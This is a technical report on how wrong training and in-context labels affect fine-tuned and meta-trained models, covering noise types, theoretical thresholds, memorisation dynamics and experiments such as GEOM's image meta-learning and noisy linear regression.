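# Wrong labels in training and at inference: how well fine-tuned models withstand them across datasets

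## Where a wrong label can enter

A label is the answer paired with an example, such as "positive" for a favourable film review or "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Machine-learning models learn from these pairs. Label noise means that some of the labels are wrong. Labels can be wrong because annotators get tired, instructions are ambiguous, or nobody checks automatic labels. In their survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) put reported error rates in real-world datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%.

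Most research on wrong labels concerns mistakes in training data. Large language models can also pick up a task from a few labelled examples in their input, with no further training, so a wrong label can now do harm at inference too. There is no obvious reason to expect the same amount of harm in both cases.

### How a model comes to sort reviews

Suppose a company wants software that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It would normally start with a pretrained language model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gradually adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the answer. The pretrained model has processed many reviews, but it hasn't yet been trained to sort them.

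Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task. For each review, the model outputs a probability for "positive" and one for "negative". A loss function measures how far this output is from the recorded label, which is the training target, and an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Even if the company deleted the reviews afterwards, what the model learned from them would remain in the weights and affect every later prediction.

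In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts some labelled reviews (the context) and one unlabelled review (the query) into the model's input, and the model supplies the missing label. The labelled reviews affect the model only while they are in its input. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 context examples, as many as GPT-3's input window would hold.

Meta-training is training on many small tasks so that a model learns to use the context of a new one. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, gave a simple recipe for language models. Each training step picks one task from a large collection and draws k + 1 labelled examples from it. The model receives the first k with their labels and the last without. The label of that last example is the training target, so training raises the probability

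P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁),

where each x is an input and each y its label. At inference, the stage at which the finished model makes predictions, the layout stays the same, but the task is new and the weights no longer change. Review sorting could be that new task, for a model whose meta-training covered question answering and paraphrase detection. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, applied the same idea to images, with five classes and five context examples of each.

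The vocabulary in this literature is confusing. Context examples are also called "demonstrations", "shots" and "support set", and *MetaICL* calls them "training examples" even at inference, when no training takes place.

### One mistake, several places

Take a review that reads "I went in dreading it and came out grinning", and suppose that somebody has filed it as negative.

If the review is in the fine-tuning data, its wrong label is a training target. The optimizer adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to predict "negative" for this review and, to some degree, for similar ones. Thousands of correct labels may counteract this, but the wrong label still affects the weights. Training-time noise is any wrong label in data used to set the weights.

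A wrong label can enter meta-training in two places. It can be on one of the k context examples while the target, the label of the last review, is correct. The model then gets a lower loss by answering correctly despite the misleading example, which could plausibly teach it to treat its context with some caution. Or the context can be clean and the target wrong, in which case training penalises the right answer. "Noise in meta-training" could mean either, and the two may well have opposite effects. Braccaioli and colleagues described the wrong labels they put into meta-training as mistakes in the demonstrations and did not mention altered targets. Some training schemes mix the two because they compute a loss on every label in the sequence, so each label is first a target and then context for the labels after it.

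The review may also appear in the context of a model whose weights are fixed, which is called inference-time noise. It can spoil the answer to any query that shares the context, but it has no effect beyond that context. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) defines the task this way and adds a search step that fetches the most relevant labelled examples for each query from a larger pool. A wrong label in the pool has no effect until the search fetches it for a query.

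Finally, the review may belong to the test set, the held-out examples used to measure accuracy. Its label is then a scoring label. A model that correctly answers "positive" loses a mark, while one that reproduces the mistake gets credit for it. The wrong label changes the measured accuracy without changing the model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that 2.90% of the labels in the test set of IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, are wrong. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong across the whole corpus of RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents.

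The phrase "test-time noise" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean wrong labels in the context, which can change the model's prediction, or wrong labels used for scoring, which can change only the score. In this report, "inference-time noise" always means wrong labels in the context.

Careful experiments distinguish between the places where wrong labels can enter. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) added random errors to numerical labels and used separate symbols for the size of the error in training (σ_train) and in the context at inference (σ_test). They scored every prediction against the query's true value. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupts only training labels and scores every run on clean held-out labels. But the rows used to set the model's temperatures, which adjust how confident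 its probabilities are, also come from the corrupted training file and have the same share of wrong labels.

Results can be very misleading when the test labels aren't clean. In *TrustNet* (2020), accuracy on noisy test labels first fell and then rose as the noise increased. It rose because the most common wrong labels had come to outnumber the correct ones, and the model's predictions matched those wrong labels.

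### Kinds of noise

The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. To set it, some experimenters flip each label independently with a fixed probability, while others corrupt an exact number of labels. The choice hardly matters with ten thousand training reviews, but it does in a context of eight labelled examples. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, 43% of these contexts contain no wrong labels, while nearly one in five contain two or more, a noise rate of at least 25% for those queries.

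The noise rate does not specify which wrong label replaces the right one. In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With c classes and a noise rate τ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each of the other classes with probability τ/(c − 1). This is the easiest noise to inject and probably the least realistic. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares it to labellers who maliciously assign labels at random.

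With class-dependent noise, some confusions can be more likely than others. For example, a labeller working from blurry pictures is more likely to mistake a truck for an automobile than for a frog. In the strictest version, pair noise, labels from each class can change to only one other class.

In feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the individual example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that symmetric and class-dependent noise both give every example in a class the same chance of being mislabeled, though some are harder to label than others. Human mistakes are usually feature-dependent. For example, people are more likely to mislabel an ironic review than a gushing one.

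The differences become visible with a third class. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) uses a real three-class task, in which one-star, three-star and five-star Amazon reviews form the classes of sentiment. The table gives invented figures for the chance, in per cent, of each recorded label at an overall noise rate of 30%.

| Type of noise | True class of the review | Recorded as negative | Recorded as neutral | Recorded as positive |
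|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Negative | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Symmetric | Neutral | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Symmetric | Positive | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Class-dependent | Negative | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Class-dependent | Neutral | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Class-dependent | Positive | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| Feature-dependent | Positive, enthusiastic | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| Feature-dependent | Positive, lukewarm | 9 | 46 | 45 |

If half the positive reviews are enthusiastic and half lukewarm, the last two rows average out to 5, 25 and 70, the same as the class-dependent row for positive reviews. A summary by class would therefore show no difference between class-dependent and feature-dependent noise. But under feature-dependent noise, almost all the enthusiastic reviews are labeled correctly, while the lukewarm ones are most often labeled "neutral".

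With only two classes, each example has one possible wrong label, so class-dependent noise can only mean that the classes have different error rates, such as 10% for negative reviews and 30% for positive ones. Real error rates also vary by class. In RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach found 1.5% of labels wrong in the résumé category and 31.3% in the letter category.

All of this assumes that a correct label exists, but some mixed reviews presumably have none. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag 1,310 suspicious IMDB labels and showed each review to five workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers endorsed it, which gave 725 errors. A majority agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of those, and the other 552 had no majority for any label. Part of this came from how the researchers asked the question, since a new protocol in *Detecting Label Errors by using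 Pre-Trained Language Models* cut the number of IMDB reviews without a majority by 35%.

### Random labels and wrong labels

A dataset with "50% random labels" has fewer than 50% wrong labels, because some random labels are correct by chance. In the review example, which has two classes, about half of the random labels are correct, so only about 25% of all labels are wrong. In general, if uniform random draws from c classes replace a share r of the labels, the expected noise rate is r(1 − 1/c). For r = 50%, that is 33% with three classes and 42% with six.

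In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, a paper on in-context learning, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of test. In one, they drew random labels from all the classes, including the correct one, so in a two-class task with 16 context examples, about eight labels remain correct. Reporting all 16 as wrong would overstate the noise by a factor of two. In the other, they fixed the percentage of correct labels and made all the others wrong.

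*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) defines symmetric noise inconsistently. It describes the noise as a random choice among all classes, including the true one, but gives a formula that always picks a wrong class. On a two-class task, "40% symmetric noise" could therefore mean that 40% or 20% of the labels are wrong, and readers have to check which.

The two scales also have different endpoints. On two-class data, fully random labels are about half wrong and carry no information about the reviews, whereas labels that are all wrong still sort the reviews perfectly, with the class names swapped. At a noise rate of 100%, the task is in that sense different, and a drop in accuracy may mean that the model has followed its examples.

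### Measuring the damage

A common summary is sensitivity, the slope of a straight line fitted to performance against label quality. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) introduced it for in-context learning as the coefficient β₁ in

y = β₀ + β₁s,

where y is performance and s the percentage of context labels that are correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, took over the method but put the share of wrong labels on the horizontal axis, which reverses the sign. Say a review sorter scores 92% with clean labels, 84% with a quarter of them wrong and 76% with half of them wrong. Each extra percentage point of wrong labels costs 0.32 points of accuracy. The sensitivity is −0.32 on Wang and colleagues' axis and +0.32 on the older one. The intercept β₀ changes its meaning too, from accuracy with all labels correct (92%) to accuracy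 with none correct (60%, if the line holds that far).

A slope can be the same for a model whose accuracy declines steadily and one whose accuracy stays flat and then collapses. It also makes weak models look robust, because a model that only guesses has little accuracy to lose and a slope close to zero. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* therefore also reports accuracy with correct labels, along with a ratio. This ratio is the accuracy lost by replacing correct context labels with random ones, divided by the accuracy gained by providing correct examples instead of none. If accuracy is 90% with correct labels, 85% with random labels and 70% with no examples, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25.

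It is hard to compare the damage from wrong labels in training and at inference because the same share can mean very different numbers of mistakes. A quarter of 16 context labels is four mistakes, while a quarter of 10,000 fine-tuning labels is 2,500. Wang and colleagues removed that difference by using the same 16 labelled examples once for fine-tuning and once as context, and their language models were more sensitive to the noise in fine-tuning. Braccaioli and colleagues put the same number of wrong labels into the contexts of their image models, either during meta-training or at inference, and found that the noise at inference did more harm.

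## What theory predicts for each case

Training on partly wrong labels often works even though the model can't identify which ones are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over thousands of training examples, they largely cancel out, but they may not when the model sees only a few labelled examples in its context at inference.

### Why evenly spread errors cancel out

In the task of sorting reviews into negative, neutral and positive, suppose that 20% of the reviews similar to a given one are negative, 50% are neutral and 30% are positive. The best any classifier can do on such reviews is to answer "neutral". The best possible classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, always picks the most probable class, so noise does lasting harm only if it changes which class is most probable.

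Symmetric noise at a rate τ is equivalent to replacing a share r = τc/(c − 1) of the labels with random draws from all c classes. These draws add the same amount to every class. If pₖ is the true probability of class k for some input, and qₖ is the probability that the recorded label is k, then

qₖ = (1 − r)pₖ + r/c.

While r is below 1, the class with the highest pₖ also has the highest qₖ, so the Bayes classifier stays the same. The share r reaches 1 at a noise rate of (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes, 67% for three and 90% for ten. At that point the labels are random, and beyond it the order of the classes reverses.

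In the example, a noise rate of 30% changes the shares from 20, 50 and 30% to 26, 42.5 and 31.5%. At 60% noise they become 32, 35 and 33%, so "neutral" still leads, but by two points instead of 20.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this threshold a learner matches the Bayes classifier's accuracy if its estimates of the label probabilities become exact with unlimited data. Some neural networks meet that condition. The researchers also trained image networks on the ten-class datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and accuracy fell only slowly until the noise rate approached 90%.

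Unlimited data is a strong assumption, because a lead of two points takes many more examples to detect than a lead of twenty. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the extra error. The part of the bound that depends on the number of examples n is proportional to 1/((1 − r)√n). To keep that part constant at 60% noise in the three-class task, a learner would need a hundred times as many examples as with clean labels. The bound describes a worst case, and in the experiments of *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), the number of correct labels needed grew only slightly faster than the ratio of wrong to correct labels.

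The choice of loss function also matters, since a real network may be unable to represent the label probabilities exactly. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, considered losses with a special property: for any output of the model, the losses for all c possible labels add up to the same constant C. If R is the expected loss on clean labels, the expected loss under symmetric noise is

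Cτ/(c − 1) + (1 − r)R.

For some loss functions, label noise adds a constant to the expected loss and shrinks the rest, so the same model minimises the expected loss on both clean and noisy labels. Mean absolute error has this property, but cross-entropy, the usual loss in fine-tuning, doesn't. Even for mean absolute error, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

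### Errors that go one way

The threshold is lower if all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. Suppose that a share τ of photographs that certainly show trucks are labeled "automobile" and the rest are labeled correctly. "Automobile" becomes the more common label once τ passes 50%, however many classes the task has.

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues put the tipping point at s/(s + 1) when each class's wrong labels spread over s other classes. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several methods designed for noisy labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy on clean test labels for CleanLab, which removes suspect examples from the training data.

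| Wrong classes for each true class | Predicted tipping point | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88.4 | 83.4 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 88.9 | 86.3 | 73.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 88.9 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 50.7 |

Accuracy collapses roughly where the formula predicts, although with five wrong classes it has already dropped a long way at 80% noise.

These tipping points apply to inputs that clearly belong to one class. Ambiguous inputs can tip at much lower error rates. If 10% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones have the wrong label, "positive" is the more common label only for reviews with more than a two-thirds chance of being positive. A model fitted to these labels without correction therefore wrongly classifies reviews as negative when their chance of being positive is between one half and two thirds. Priebe and colleagues cite a formula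 by which unequal error rates of this size can double the error of the best classifier, even though both rates are well below 50%.

Zhu and colleagues proved that only symmetric noise is harmless for every possible dataset, though its rate may vary from input to input. If every input belongs to just one class, the noise need not be symmetric, as long as each input's correct label is more likely than any single wrong one.

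### Errors that gather in one place

Feature-dependent noise can break even that weaker condition when few labels are wrong overall. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong and all the errors fall on one eighth of the inputs. Then 80% of the labels in that eighth are wrong, and training on more data with the same noise will only reinforce the wrong answers there.

Oyen and colleagues tested this on artificial data, points in a plane drawn from up to ten overlapping classes. They trained a small network on 100 points per class, five times from different random starts. The most harmful noise gave points far from any class boundary their most likely wrong label. It significantly lowered accuracy at noise rates of only 10 and 20%. When the researchers made every point equally likely to be mislabeled and let only the choice of wrong label depend on the point, they could not statistically distinguish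 the results from those of class-dependent noise. Which points are mislabeled therefore seems to matter more than which wrong label they receive.

The 10% danger level doesn't apply to ordinary datasets, because the researchers designed this noise to do as much harm as possible, while people mostly mislabel ambiguous examples near a boundary. Their CIFAR-10 tests gave milder results with feature-dependent noise, which depended on how closely an image resembled other classes. At a noise rate of 20%, all four methods they compared scored between 86 and 91% under both class-dependent and feature-dependent noise. At 40%, with two wrong classes for each true class, each method scored two to eight points lower under feature-dependent noise than under class-dependent noise.

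No algorithm can fully repair this kind of damage from the noisy labels alone. Zhu and colleagues showed that if the noise changes the most probable label on a share ε of the inputs, the extra error in the worst case is at least ε(c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. This is the error that random guessing on those inputs would add. For two classes, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also gives a worst-case minimum error that grows in proportion to the noise level. The share ε can be far smaller than the noise rate. Zhu and colleagues estimated it at no more than 4% for one set of human labels with 40% errors.

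### Early learning and later memorisation

The theory so far describes a learner that estimates how common each label is among similar inputs. A large network can also fit every training label individually, including the wrong ones, though this usually happens late in training.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that this happens even in a simple linear classifier, if the data have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the model's output and the recorded label. At first the model gives all classes similar probabilities, so all examples have about the same influence and the correctly labeled majority determines the direction in which the weights move.

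Later in training, the wrong labels gain influence relative to the correct ones. Suppose 10 labels in 100 are wrong and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9. Each correctly labelled example then has a gap of 0.1 and each wrongly labelled one a gap of 0.9, so the 10 wrong labels together have as much influence as the 90 correct ones (10 × 0.9 = 90 × 0.1 = 9). With so many dimensions available, further training can fit each wrong label through features peculiar to that example.

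*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured the two stages in a small network trained on MNIST with symmetric noise. At a 40% noise rate, the network predicted the true digit for about 96% of the mislabelled training images after five epochs (passes through the training data). After 200 epochs, it predicted the wrong recorded label for 98% of them. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over ten runs.

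| Noise rate in training | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

The best accuracies fit the theory of the 90% threshold well, though finding exactly when to stop training requires clean test labels. The final accuracies are close to the share of correct labels, which is roughly what a model would score by copying the label of one similar training image, so most of the benefit of averaging had gone by then. When every training label was wrong, the final accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% of random guessing, as expected from the reversal above the threshold.

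Pretraining can lengthen the period before a model starts to memorise wrong labels. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. After a short phase of rapid learning, performance stayed level for several epochs before the model began to memorise wrong labels. During this plateau, 30% label noise lowered the validation score by only 0.9%. The same architecture with random starting weights had no plateau.

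A model can memorise wrong labels and still answer new inputs well. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong sums. The models first gave the right answer even to the mislabelled additions and later memorised the wrong sums, but stayed almost perfect on new additions. For about half of the memorised errors, the researchers could still recover the right answer halfway through the network's layers.

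The order of events isn't universal either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to separate cats from dogs and added automobile pictures with random labels, which made up a fifth of the training set. The larger, deeper networks did best on new cats and dogs after they had fitted all the random labels, so stopping early brought no visible gain. The same happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that models fitted wrong labels slightly faster than clean ones from the start when each update used the whole training set. *NoiseBench* (2024) found no separate early stage with real annotator errors.

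Fine-tuned models can also lose accuracy at noise levels well below the thresholds, as two-class models did at 40% noise in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). Below a threshold, the labels still make accurate learning possible, but a training run may not achieve it.

### Five labels and a vote

Suppose a context has five classes with five examples each, the layout that Braccaioli and colleagues used for images, and a model always recognises which five examples belong to the same class as the query. The model can learn the name of that class only from the five labels, so it answers with the most common one and breaks ties at random. The labels have symmetric noise at rate τ, with independent errors.

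Three or more correct labels always win the vote. With two correct labels, the outcome depends on the three wrong ones:

- All three differ (probability 6/16), and the correct label wins.
- Two agree (9/16), and the correct label wins the tie half the time.
- All three agree (1/16), and the correct label loses.

Two correct labels therefore win with probability 6/16 + 9/32 = 21/32. A single correct label can win only a five-way tie, which hardly ever happens.

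At a noise rate of 24%, three or more labels are correct in 90.7% of cases and exactly two in 8.0%. The vote is right 90.7 + 8.0 × 21/32 ≈ 95.9% of the time. At 48% noise, these shares are 53.7% and 29.9%, and the vote is right 73.6% of the time, including the rare five-way ties it wins.

For five classes the theoretical threshold is 80%, so with unlimited examples a noise rate of 48% would do no harm. Here it reduces accuracy by more than a quarter, although recognition is perfect. The only difference is the number of labels. At 48% noise, a single label would be right 52% of the time, a vote among 25 labels would be right about 99% of the time, and a vote among 100 would be wrong less than once in a million.

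Errors within one context are also correlated. If three of the five examples of a class have the same wrong label, every query of that class gets the same wrong answer until the context changes. An average accuracy of 74% would therefore combine many contexts in which the model gets a class right with others in which it gets every query of that class wrong.

Fine-tuning on thousands of examples avoids this problem because many labels influence each answer, but fine-tuning on very few examples does not. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare class before it predicted that class at all. Wang and colleagues' matched experiment used only 16 examples in total, so fine-tuning could do little to average out mistakes in the labels.

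### Inferring which task is meant

The vote treats the labels as the model's only source of information. But a pretrained language model has already processed many reviews and learned how words such as "positive" relate to them.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats in-context learning as a guess about which task the examples come from. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possible task, here from pretraining, and revises it according to how well the task explains the examples. If θ stands for a possible task and x for the query, the probability of an answer y is

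P(y | context, x) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | context, x),

summed over all tasks θ. The context doesn't teach the model the task from scratch but selects one that it can already do. The paper proves that the predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided the right task is distinct enough from the others. Without that condition, the expected error still falls as the individual examples get longer, because the inputs themselves carry information about the task.

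The theorem concerns examples that follow a single task, but a small extension gives predictions for wrong labels. Suppose the task is either ordinary sentiment classification or the same task with the names "positive" and "negative" swapped, and the model treats each context label as 90% reliable. Every correct label then multiplies the odds in favour of ordinary sentiment by 9, and every wrong label divides them by 9.

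With 4 wrong labels among 16, the evidence favours ordinary sentiment by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one, and the mistakes do almost no harm. With 8 wrong labels, the evidence cancels out and the answer depends on the prior, which presumably favours the ordinary meaning of the words. With 12 wrong labels, the evidence favours the swapped task just as strongly, and the model should reverse its answers unless its prior against that task is enormous.

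This would explain why Min and colleagues found that random context labels barely reduced accuracy on many tasks. The texts, the set of possible labels and the format can indicate the task even when labels are paired with texts at random. The explanation isn't conclusive, since a model that ignored the labels would produce the same result. Contexts with mostly wrong labels are a better test, because only a model that uses the labels should reverse its answers.

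If the class names mean nothing outside the context, pretraining gives no reason to prefer one pairing of names with classes over another. The pairing then has to come from the labels, and the prediction is close to that of the five-label vote. A good Bayesian reasoner could do somewhat better than the vote because it could also use the fact that no two classes share a name.

The damage also depends on the label error rate the model assumes. If it treated labels as only 60% reliable, each label would change the odds by a factor of 1.5, and 12 wrong labels out of 16 would favour the swapped task by only about 26 to one. A prior of 100 to one for ordinary sentiment would outweigh that. Meta-training only on clean contexts would not teach the model to allow for wrong labels.

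## Models trained to learn from examples: wrong labels in training or at inference

Braccaioli and colleagues' model, GEOM, sorts images into classes after receiving a few labelled examples of each. They tested how it copes with wrong labels in those examples at inference after meta-training only on correct ones. They also tested the reverse, with wrong labels during meta-training and correct ones at inference.

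The images come from Meta-Album, a collection of 30 datasets in ten domains, including large animals, plant diseases, vehicles and text characters. The version in this experiment contains 163,200 images. GEOM trained on 3,270 classes and then classified images from 810 new classes in the same domains.

Each task has five classes with five labelled examples of each, which makes 25 context labels, plus a query. GEOM processes a task in three steps:

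1. ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the photo collection ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. A small trainable layer turns each label into 256 more numbers.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, processes the examples together with the query, and a final layer picks one of the five labels.

The labels are numbers from one to five, shared by thousands of classes, so "3" may mean a species of bird in one task and a type of truck in another. GEOM can infer what "3" means only from the context.

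The researchers made 0, 2, 6 or 12 of the 25 context labels wrong, for noise rates of 0, 8, 24 and 48%. They describe these contexts as 100, 90, 75 and 50% correct, rounding the last three figures.

With clean labels throughout, accuracy averages 70.9% over the 30 datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The rows for 21 datasets leave out microscopy, remote sensing and vehicles.

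| Wrong labels per context | Noise rate | Datasets averaged | Loss from noise at inference | Loss from noise in meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 25 | 8% | 21 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 6 of 25 | 24% | 30 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 12 of 25 | 48% | 21 | about 22 | about 6 |

At every rate, wrong labels did more harm at inference than in training. Six wrong labels in each training context made almost no difference, but twelve lowered accuracy. The gain at the lowest rate is too small to mean much, since each result averages only three runs.

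### How much GEOM relies on the labels

Braccaioli and colleagues call GEOM robust because it still works well when about a quarter of its context labels are wrong. They suggest that meta-training makes a model rely less on how inputs and labels are paired and more on other aspects of the examples. They cite Min and colleagues, whose language models often did nearly as well with random context labels as with correct ones.

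That explanation doesn't fit GEOM. A language model can learn what "positive" means during pretraining, but GEOM learns no such meaning for "3". If GEOM didn't use which label goes with which image, it would score about 20% with or without label noise.

A simpler explanation is that the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. When exactly 6 of the 25 examples, chosen at random, have wrong labels, the five-label vote described earlier is right 97.2% of the time. With exactly 12 wrong labels, it is right 75.5% of the time. Both rates are slightly higher than with independent errors, because the number of wrong labels can't exceed 6 or 12.

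GEOM also makes mistakes on clean contexts, so a fair prediction has to include them. Suppose it matches the query to the right class with probability a, and the vote gives that class its right name with probability v. Its accuracy is then

av + (1 − a)(1 − v)/4.

The second term covers cases in which GEOM picks the wrong class but the vote happens to give that class the query's correct label. The value of *a* comes from accuracy on clean contexts.

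At the other extreme, GEOM might copy the label of a single matching image. Then v would be the share of correct labels, 76% or 52%. The table compares both predictions with the measured accuracy, in per cent.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Noise rate at inference | Measured accuracy | Prediction: vote of five | Prediction: one label copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy large-animal dataset | 96.5 | 24% | 93.4 | 93.9 | 73.6 |
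| The same dataset | 96.5 | 48% | 72.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| A harder small-animal dataset | 57.0 | 24% | 47.7 | 55.7 | 45.9 |
| The same dataset | 57.0 | 48% | 35.8 | 45.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of 30 datasets | 70.9 | 24% | 64.9 | 69.1 | 55.6 |
| Average of 21 datasets | 73.5 | 48% | about 51.5 | 57.1 | 41.4 |

On the easy dataset, the vote predicts the accuracy to within one percentage point, so GEOM evidently used several labels at once. More than half the classes in the large-animal datasets resemble ImageNet classes, so ResNet-50 could probably already separate them before GEOM's training began.

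On the harder dataset, accuracy is much closer to what copying one label would give, and the averages lie between the two predictions. This is possibly because the five examples of a class look less alike in harder datasets. The transformer may then give most weight to the one or two images closest to the query, which leaves fewer other labels to outweigh a wrong one. The experiment didn't measure those weights, so this is a guess. But the figures don't support the idea that GEOM relies little on its context labels. It copes with some wrong labels because it can average over several, and it seems to do so less well on harder images.

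### Why noise in meta-training did less harm

Braccaioli and colleagues mislabeled 2, 6 or 12 of the 25 context examples, so the training targets seem to have stayed correct during meta-training.

If so, no training step penalised the right answer. With six wrong labels, a vote among all five examples of a class nearly always gives the correct target, and the same method works on clean contexts. With twelve, the vote misses the target about a quarter of the time even if GEOM recognises every image. This makes the training signal much less clear, which may explain the loss of about six points.

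Fine-tuning on a mislabelled dataset trains a model on wrong targets, which would be a different test. Symmetric errors might still largely cancel out over GEOM's 300,000 training iterations, while errors in one direction could do lasting damage. The experiment provides little evidence about either case.

Several other features of the design also favoured training:

- **No fixed class names.** A wrong "3" on a picture of a parrot is an error only within that task, because "3" means something else in other tasks. In ordinary fine-tuning, the class names stay the same, so a wrong label can link the picture to the wrong name for good. Braccaioli and colleagues take the small loss as evidence that GEOM uses its context rather than memorised pairings. That is probably right, but meta-training offered few stable pairings to memorise in the first place.
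- **Changing errors.** Every noisy context had a fixed number of mistakes, which suggests that the researchers chose new ones for each task. An image with a wrong label in one task would then usually have a correct one in the next. In a mislabelled dataset, the same image is wrong every time.
- **Fixed image features.** ResNet-50's weights didn't change, so wrong labels couldn't damage its ability to tell images apart.
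- **Choice of the final model.** The researchers kept the version of GEOM with the highest accuracy on 50,000 validation tasks from the held-out classes. If the noise was only in training, those tasks had correct labels, and the choice would have avoided versions that had begun to memorise mistakes.

The last point could matter a lot, because Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network lost much of its accuracy late in training. GEOM can get worse with further training even on clean labels. When it was trained on the collection without the character datasets, its validation accuracy peaked within 200 passes of 500 iterations each and then declined.

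The two conditions also differ in how familiar the contexts are at inference. After training on noisy contexts, GEOM can easily handle clean ones because they are like its training contexts without the mistakes, whereas noisy contexts are a new kind of problem for a model trained on clean ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed how much such coverage can matter, though their experiment did not involve label noise. They trained two small transformers to continue mathematical curves from examples. Both were trained on the same four simple waves, but the first was also trained on the sum of two of them, and the second on a fifth simple wave. On sums of waves, most of them new to both models, the first model's average squared error was about one-fifteenth of the second's when given more than ten examples. If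 noisy contexts work the same way, including some in training should help a model handle noise at inference.

### Training on noise to prepare for noise

GEOM's experiment had noise in training or at inference, but never in both. Cheng and colleagues tested noise in both on linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

Each task has a hidden list of 20 weights, w. An input x is also a list of 20 numbers, and its correct label is wᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries. The model receives examples of x with their labels and has to predict the label of a new x. The entries of w and x come from a standard normal distribution, so correct labels have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5.

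The noise also differs from GEOM's, which made a few labels completely wrong. Here, the researchers moved every label by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The largest σ in the training experiment was 1, less than a quarter of the labels' spread, so even this "large" noise is fairly mild.

They first trained a transformer on clean labels and added noise only at inference. They estimated that performance stayed comparable to the clean case up to σ = 0.45 for normally distributed errors, and up to 0.43 and 0.39 for two types of error that can only raise a label. Errors in one direction did little extra harm here, probably because they were unrelated to the inputs and couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a different w.

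The limits on σ for different types of noise aren't directly comparable. Multiplicative noise changes each label in proportion to its size, so its limit of 0.23 is a fraction of the label. For a typical label of 4.5, that is an error of about 1.0, which is more than twice the limit for normally distributed errors. The lower σ therefore doesn't show that multiplicative noise does more harm.

Cheng and colleagues trained separate models with different amounts of noise and tested them all on the same prompts. With little noise at inference, the models performed about equally well. When noise at inference exceeded σ = 0.5, the models trained with substantial noise did clearly better than those trained with little or none.

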